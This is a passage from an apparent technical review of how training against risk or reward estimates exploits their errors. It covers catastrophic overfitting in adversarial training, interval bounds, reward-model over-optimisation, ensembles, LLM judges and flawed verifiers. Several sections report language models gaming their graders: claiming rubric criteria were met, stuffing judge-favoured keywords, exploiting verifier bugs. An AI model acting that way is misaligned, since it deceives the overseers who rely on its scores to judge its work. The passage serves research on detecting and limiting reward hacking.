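Other measurements also indicate that training weakened the attack itself. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack found on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. Images that the attack produced from the trained network were less effective against networks with no defence, fooling one of them 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images produced from the ordinary network. If the trained network had only learned to recognise the attack's pattern, those images should have remained just as effective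 against other networks.

A risk estimator that searches for bad inputs could fail in the same way, because training against an importance-sampling estimate is also a form of adversarial training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Partly because of these results, researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training as ineffective. Wong and colleagues showed that it could work on CIFAR-10 if each attack started from a random point within the allowed range. Classifiers trained with the random start had 44.01% accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts, while those trained without it had 0.00%.

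The classifiers that scored zero first became fairly robust during training, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a collapse around epoch 23 of 30. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches during a similar run.

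| Measurement | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion: accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion: accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion: gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pan: accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Pan: accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |

A developer who watched only the FGSM accuracy would think that the classifier had suddenly become twice as robust. Checking FGSM against PGD earlier in training wouldn't have given much warning either. For the 22 epochs before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, and then the FGSM estimate became useless within one epoch.

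FGSM works at first partly because the network's initial weights are random. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in a one-layer image network with random weights and many filters. ARC's guarantee for wide networks is also limited to random weights.

A small change in the network can make the estimate inaccurate. In a one-layer network with four filters, FGSM training turned one filter into an edge detector that greatly amplified slight noise, and the weights attached to it grew. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

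Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training makes this change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, even before the collapse, a few attacked images have a lower loss than the originals. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the picture. This is close to the 2016 explanation of label leaking.

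Pan argues that the weights drift into the collapse and that the training loss does little to prevent this. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, and then moved in small steps from that average to the collapsed weights. Along this path, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and was no lower at the end. If Pan is right, training can produce an error that doesn't lower the risk estimate, as long as the error doesn't raise it.

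This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where FGSM accuracy doubled, which suggests that the collapse did lower the training loss there. Part of the difference may come from Pan's setup, which spreads 40% of each training label evenly over the ten classes. The average loss then can't fall below about 1.44, compared with 2.30 for a blind guess, so even a large change in accuracy changes the loss by a modest percentage.

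### Random starts and aligned gradients

The random start was the first successful repair. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already found that it helped prevent label leaking. Wong and colleagues thought it worked by exposing the classifier to a wider variety of changes, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found evidence against this. They trained a classifier with a PGD attack that could only change each pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, and it reached 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for unrestricted PGD.

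They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, so the loss is closer to linear over the distance the attack covers. An FGSM step of 7 levels without a random start gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% they measured with one. The repair therefore has a limit, and FGSM training with a random start worked up to an ε of 9 levels but fell to 0% accuracy at 10.

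"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" proposed a penalty called GradAlign, which adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss and so directly penalizes bending the loss surface. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every ε tested, including 32 levels, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It makes FGSM training about three times slower. The penalty also has to target the particular assumption the attack relies on, so a developer could write it only after finding out which assumption was failing.

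Training with a two-step PGD attack also collapsed, though only at a larger ε.

Tramèr and colleagues instead generated many of the attacked images from other networks with fixed weights, so the classifier in training couldn't weaken those attacks by changing its own weights. The worst error rate against attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. The classifier remained about as vulnerable as before to strong attacks that used its own gradients, so the method helped only against attackers who couldn't see its weights.

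### How reliable the repairs are

By 2026 there were more than twenty fast methods of this kind. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that add noise, penalise unusual attacked images, or adapt the attack's step size. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared them using the same network, data and training schedule. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ±. AutoAttack is a strong combination of several attacks.

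| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| LIET, which removes label information | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| ELLE, which encourages a linear loss | 77.8% | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 minutes |
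| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |

The best fast method almost matched PGD in well under half the time. The random start had a much larger spread than most of the others, so its result depends partly on chance.

All these figures also reflect another repair, which uses a stronger attack to decide when to stop training. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on images held out from training. This is why plain FGSM scored 37.3% instead of zero. Wong and colleagues had used a check that needed less computation, running five-step PGD on a single batch after each epoch. That raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 38.86%, but the classifier labelled only 71.14% of unaltered images correctly because training had stopped early. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% at an ε of 16 levels by stopping FGSM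 training early, compared with 30.65% for full PGD training.

The attack used for testing must be strong enough that the classifier can't resist it just by distorting its loss surface. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, while ten-step PGD defeated the classifier. A developer who used the three-step test to decide when to stop training would have kept a network that the ten-step attack could fool.

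Even ten steps may not be enough. ELLE's average accuracy was 50.7% under ten-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack. The spread in its AutoAttack results is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. If so, the selection rule chose a network with almost no robustness because it scored well on the ten-step test. Since the rule used that test to choose the network, the test could not also serve as an independent check on the choice.

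Pan uses the stronger test to decide when to reset the weights instead of when to stop training. After each epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the procedure resets the weights to their running average and continues training. Pan also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the resets, compared with none of four with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

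This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The procedure reset the weights in only one of the four runs. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%, since at that rate four clean runs would still occur about 5% of the time. The result also depends on the threshold. In one run, using a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the average itself was damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Another run collapsed while its accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so the check did not detect the collapse.

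Other repairs are also less reliable than their first results suggested. The regulariser in the 2025 thesis is meant to suppress attacked images with unusually low loss, and reportedly eliminates the collapse effectively. But in the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, a version of it averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, while the best methods reached about 20%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) combines a random start, a penalty on changes in the output, and a differently shaped attack step, and reaches 49.62% on CIFAR-10. With the ordinary FGSM step instead, one run in three collapsed.

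### A bound that covers every allowed change

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the search by giving every pixel an interval containing all its allowed values, then calculating an interval for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that IBP could train large networks with proved robustness.

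*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out the calculation in terms of centres and radii. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds b, and its inputs have centres μ and radii r. Its outputs then have

centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method applies it to both ends of the interval.

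The network's last layer gives each class a score. IBP calculates a lower limit on how far the correct class's score is above each of the others (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). Putting these limits into the loss formula gives an upper bound on the worst loss. If all the limits are positive, no allowed change to the image can alter the predicted label, and the image is certified.

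The bound can be far too high. Suppose x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as if they could vary separately. It allows the first to be 0.1 while the second is −0.1, so it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The same happens in a network when two units both compute ReLU(1 + x) and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Each unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so IBP allows a difference of up to 0.2 either way.

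Interval arithmetic allows for every possible relationship between the parts instead of assuming they are independent, so it includes the actual relationship whatever the weights are.

Training can therefore change how loose the bound is but can't make it too low. Suppose the output in the example is the first unit minus w times the second, with w between 0 and 1. The output's true radius is 0.1 × (1 − w), and the IBP radius is 0.1 × (1 + w).

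| w | True radius | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training that lowers the IBP radius moves w from 1 to 0. The true radius rises, so the network gets worse by this measure as the estimate falls. But the true radius never exceeds the estimate, so a developer who needs a true radius of at most 0.12 can rely on the final network. The first network also met this requirement, but IBP couldn't prove it.

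In this example the bound becomes exact at the end of training. Gowal and colleagues similarly found that the IBP bound can be weak for an arbitrary real network, but that with a suitable loss and training schedule, the network adapts until the bound is tight. FGSM training, by contrast, produced networks on which its estimate was less accurate than on ordinary ones.

### What the bound costs

Training tightens the bound by steering the network away from calculations for which interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. Suppose a classifier compares pixels a and d by adding three differences, (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − d), and gives the correct label if the total is positive. On one image the total is 0.5, and each pixel can change by up to 0.1. The total equals a − d, so it can't fall below 0.3 and the classifier is robust on this image. IBP gives each difference a radius of 0.2 and the total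 a radius of 0.6, which puts the lower limit at −0.1. The image therefore isn't certified, and training against the bound penalises the classifier as if it were vulnerable.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer takes two values, u and v, and passes on u + v and u − v. After two layers the results are 2u and 2v, so the true radius has doubled, but the IBP radius doubles at each layer and so has quadrupled. After 20 layers, the IBP radius is 1,024 times the true radius. This loosening led ARC to prefer best guesses to provable limits. A network trained against the bound has to avoid such combinations, even when they would help it to recognise images.

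Training with bounds of this kind increases certified robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, according to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). Certified accuracy also tends to be lower than the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under strong attacks. Wong and colleagues described such a gap in 2020, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion cited it as one reason practitioners seemed to prefer adversarial training. The two figures measure different things, because an image without a certificate may still be safe.

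Developers have weakened the bound because training against it restricts the network too much. IBP is at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, but *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* reports that leading methods deliberately make the training bound unsound by shrinking it. The shrunken bound can fall below the worst loss, so training can again lower the estimate without making the network robust. Developers then need to apply a sound method after training to get any guarantee. If training has lowered the unsound bound without making the network robust, this final check will certify fewer images, but it won't certify an unsafe one.

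### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with IBP often gives better certified robustness than training with DeepZ or CROWN, which are tighter bounds. DeepZ and CROWN keep track of some of the relationships that IBP discards, and they certify more images than IBP does on a network with ordinary training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* reports that training with IBP also tends to give better ordinary accuracy. These results are unexpected if looseness causes the loss of accuracy, since a tighter bound should then help.

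The likely reason is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. They can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly, while gradient training works best when the loss changes smoothly.

A small example shows how a jump can arise. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(z) − z, where z lies in a range that includes zero. The smallest possible value is 0. IBP treats the two uses of z separately, so if z can be as high as 1, its lower bound is −1. A tighter method replaces ReLU(z) with a straight line that is never above it, either 0 or z, and chooses whichever fits better over the range. If z lies between −1.01 and 1, it chooses 0, and the lower bound is −1. If z lies between −1 and 1.01, it chooses z, which cancels the other z, and the lower bound is 0. The tighter method is never worse than IBP here and is sometimes exact, but a tiny change in the weights can change its bound by 1, while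 the IBP bound moves only from −1 to −1.01.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tighter bounds. The paradox means that a developer can't choose which risk estimator to train against by comparing how accurate the estimators are on finished models. The more accurate estimator may be better for a safety report but worse for training, even if neither can underestimate the risk.

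### Changes outside the stated set

A sound bound covers only the changes the developer specified. If the certificate allows each pixel to change by 8 levels, it doesn't cover shifting the image sideways by one pixel, because pixels near a sharp edge can change by more than 100 levels. Each certificate also applies to only one image, so the developer needs to repeat the calculation for each new image.

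Adversarial training has the same limitation, and it provides no proof of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues found that if they kept the size of the change, ε, fixed during training, the network became robust only to changes of that size, so they chose ε at random for each image. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the strong guarantees available for handwritten digits don't extend to kinds of attack that the developer left out of training.

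A proved bound on the probability of catastrophe would likewise hold only for the stated input distribution D and the stated detector C.

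## Reward models and the measured curve of over-optimisation

A researcher can check an image classifier by running a stronger attack, but the standard for a language model's answers is human judgement, which is too expensive to collect at every training step. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict human judgement, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Experiments on reward models have produced some of the most detailed measurements of how an estimate diverges from the truth during optimisation.

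### What a reward model predicts

A reward model learns from pairwise comparisons. Each comparison records a prompt, two answers and which answer a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers answer 2 to answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)).

An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

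The developer then freezes the reward model and optimises against it, usually in one of two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A developer can check the average quality of a model's answers by asking people to judge a few hundred of them, which is easier than checking a tiny risk. Training for a high score favours answers that the reward model overrates, just as training for a low risk estimate favours models whose risk is underestimated.

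### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require many human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. A language model generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

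They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. They shifted both scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

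- best-of-n selection: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The table uses made-up coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.3, and an assumed rise in the proxy score of 1.2 for each unit of d.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
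| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 1.67 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| 180,000 | 11.1 | 3.33 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 1.67 and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. At that point, the proxy score is four points higher than at the start, although the model is no better.

With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), or 10.3, and the gain disappears at d = 28. The fitted coefficients differ between the methods, so these distances can't be compared fairly, but reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach a given result. Its KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows very different amounts of optimisation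 under the two methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tests it up to n = 60,000, where its predictions are accurate. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker, because it was chosen after the full runs had been seen. It also can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. The paper tries alternatives without this flaw, but they either predict the later scores less well or need an extra coefficient. It finds no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although developers normally see only that score and not the gold score that the other formulas predict.

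Because the gold score falls, the proxy's errors can't be only independent, normally distributed noise. With such noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and a to regressional Goodhart, and most of the b term to extremal Goodhart. In the table, the difference in slope lowers the gold score by 0.2d and the b term lowers it by 0.3d². These reductions are 0.33 and 0.83 at the peak, and 0.67 and 3.33 when the gain has fallen to zero.

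### Larger estimators and more data

Larger proxies were more robust to over-optimisation. For best-of-n selection, a and b both changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size, and only b fell as the proxies grew. Even a small fall in b can move the reinforcement learning peak a long way, because its position depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0.

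More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though a and b followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Training longer on the same data didn't help. The average test loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes over the same ones, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

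The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This suggests that an estimator might be reusable on a more capable model, but the evidence comes from only two model sizes.

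*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures the effect of data more closely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, while a linear or square-root function of that number fitted much worse. The exact form is therefore less certain than the fact that returns diminish quickly.

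The paper also proves a limit. In its model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the data limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. The formula implies that a developer should increase K only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a larger K can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

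Over-optimisation isn't inevitable beyond that point in this model. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, the same kind of correction Smith and Winkler recommend. For any policy that relies only on those comparisons, the average true reward then equals the average proxy score, so the gain levels off instead of falling. Real reward models don't make this correction reliably.

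Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's performance on held-out comparisons predicts its robustness to over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust, whatever their size and training data. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and the one with the highest test loss didn't over-optimise under best-of-n selection, while others with lower losses did.

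### How well the formulas have held up

Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. With best-of-n selection, they could hardly see a fall within their limit of 12,500 answers until they reversed 25% of the labels used to train the proxies. This made the labels more realistic, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as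 well, so the data don't show which of these two curves is right.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, though one pair of coefficients won't necessarily predict the curve for a new system. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward could keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimisation increases.

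### Ensembles

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying the order of the examples and the initial weights of the scoring layer. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Invented scores for three answers illustrate these methods.

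| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overrated by one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Decent | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average ranks the first bad answer above the decent one, while the two cautious rules rank the two correctly. None of the rules catches an error that all five models share.

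The gold model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the main proxies had 44 million. With best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by a plain average, but not when they were combined by the cautious rules.

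In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, 20 times larger, and this significantly lowered performance.

Caution seems to have helped because it kept the model away from answers that some of the proxies overrated. When Coste and colleagues trained against the plain average of the five scores with noisy labels, the variance among the scores grew about two and a half times. When they penalised the variance, it grew by only about 20%.

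*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and size. The accuracy of the 25 varied by only about a percentage point on held-out data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

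Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred summaries selected by a single reward model to those of the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from different pretraining runs over-optimised least often, but they still did so when their members were small.

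Eisenstein and colleagues also found that about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but about 50% of the model's answers did after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles didn't prevent any of this, because all their members gave such answers high scores.

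Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but can make the same extrapolation errors far from their training data. An ensemble of risk estimators could have this problem too. If five estimators all treat the same features as independent, they can all return the same low estimate for a dangerous model, so the variance between their estimates will be zero.

Adding more members to the ensemble doesn't solve this. If each member's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error to 77% of a single member's, and averaging more can't reduce it below 71%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses the covariance between evaluators to study when averaging helps.

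### KL penalties, early stopping and retraining

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments. When they varied it, they found that at a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but didn't change the gold score. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting model, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that a penalty may fail altogether if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

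Stopping early requires an estimate of where the peak is, but a rough one is enough for best-of-n selection. In the made-up example, the peak is at n = 43. Stopping at n = 4 gives up 27% of the best possible gain, and continuing to n = 1,000 gives up 21%.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the point where true reward peaks the hacking threshold. If true reward falls from the start, it is best not to optimise at all. Because true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, a developer who can measure it at a few levels of optimisation can search for the threshold efficiently. The developer has no such measurements when the risk being estimated is that of a rare catastrophe.

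A milder version of best-of-n picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates by their predicted safety and task success. With ordinary best-of-n, the chosen candidates' scores had become more inflated as the number of candidates grew. Weighted random selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of prediction error.

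Developers can also retrain the reward model during training, on new comparisons of the current model's answers. Suppose they cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × ln k. In the example that peaks at d = 10.3, a second round adds 2.1, a third adds another 1.3 and a fourth another 0.9.

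*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a simulated gold standard. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. ARC's plan to update its estimator during training is broadly similar, but it can't rely on fresh labels to reveal errors about very rare catastrophes.

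### Model-written grades

Many newer systems use a language model to grade answers, often against a weighted list of criteria called a rubric. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against judges of different sizes and used a gold evaluator to rate the results on the Elo scale used in chess. With judges that answered directly, the peak gold rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1549 with 8 billion parameters and 1719 with 14 billion. The gap between the lowest and highest of these ratings corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 79% of direct comparisons.

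A larger judge helped less reliably when the judge reasoned in writing before grading. The gold score peaked at 1507 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and at 1451 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With reasoning judges, larger trained models also reached their gold peak earlier, whereas in the 2022 experiments the trained model's size had almost no effect on the peak's position.

Judges also have their own weaknesses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The original judge gave a set of answers an average score of 0.83, but a language model instructed to watch for such shortcuts gave the same answers an average of 0.42. After 600 training steps, all eight sampled answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the scores no longer distinguished better answers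 from worse ones on those prompts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that identified which keywords a judge rewarded and wrapped every explanation in boilerplate containing them. The researchers had tuned another judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The judge had therefore over-fitted to the 15 directories before anyone trained a model against it.

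### When the gold score is wrong

The main weakness of the gold-and-proxy design is that the gold score also comes from a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say their experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want, and they warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, training can exploit that error while both scores rise, and the measured curve will understate the over-optimisation.

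In one of the paper's examples, the gold model makes a mistake. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n selection returned "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this higher, at 0.55, so by its standard the extra optimisation had improved the answer.

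Eisenstein and colleagues mainly evaluated their models with a larger reward model trained on the same kind of preference data as the proxies. When they switched to PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, they found more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. The first evaluator had apparently shared some of the proxies' errors.

Later studies use more independent evaluators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree. It treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth. When human grades in medicine and science are used as the reference, the three models have F1 scores (which account for both missed and false positives) of 79% to 81%, so they match human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

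*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that an imperfect gold judge can still reveal over-optimisation, because a constant bias moves the whole curve up or down and can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. This is correct for constant biases, but many biases vary with the kind of answer. If a gold judge unfairly marks down long answers and training makes answers longer, the gold score can fall even though quality hasn't changed.

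### Rewards with exact answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers researchers can check without a gold model. As n grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n selection rose and then fell, so the pattern isn't just a product of imperfect gold models. The paper's remedy is to lower the reward model's score for answers unlike those in its training data. With this change, accuracy kept improving as n increased.

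Developers now often train reasoning models on such tasks, with a program called a verifier giving the reward. If the verifier is exact, the estimate and the truth are the same, but many verifiers have gaps. For example, code can pass every available test and still fail on other inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into verifiers for mathematics, code and structured commands. Simple search and reinforcement learning methods exploited these bugs to produce outputs with high rewards and low correctness. The paper recommends testing a verifier on many unusual inputs before training, to find wrong answers that it accepts.

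*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises a fixed verifier's reward while lowering correctness. In simple simulated tasks, using occasional audits to correct the direction of training reduced exploitation of the verifier and increased correctness.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) may be the cleanest version of the gold-and-proxy experiment. It uses written rules that a program can apply exactly, so the true reward is known and no gold model is needed. The study corrupts one stage of the reward calculation at a time, producing seven faulty verifiers. In every repeated run, training against one that gave credit too easily led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second overgenerous verifier, built differently, did more damage.

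## Safety critics and Bayesian bounds that err towards caution

A developer who expects training to exploit low estimates of harm can deliberately build an estimator that errs high. Researchers have tried this mostly in reinforcement learning with a safety constraint. The agent, which may be a robot or a bidding program, earns reward for its task and incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as hitting an obstacle. Its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, must maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d.

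Much of an action's cost may come later, so the developer trains a network called a cost critic to estimate the total cost from then on, given a situation and an action. This estimate corresponds to q, and the true expected cost to p. Unlike a frozen reward model, the critic keeps learning from what happens when the agent acts.

### How a policy finds the actions its critic underestimates

A common method trains the policy to maximise

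estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − d),

where the penalty weight λ is never negative. The weight rises while the estimated cost is above d and falls while it is below.

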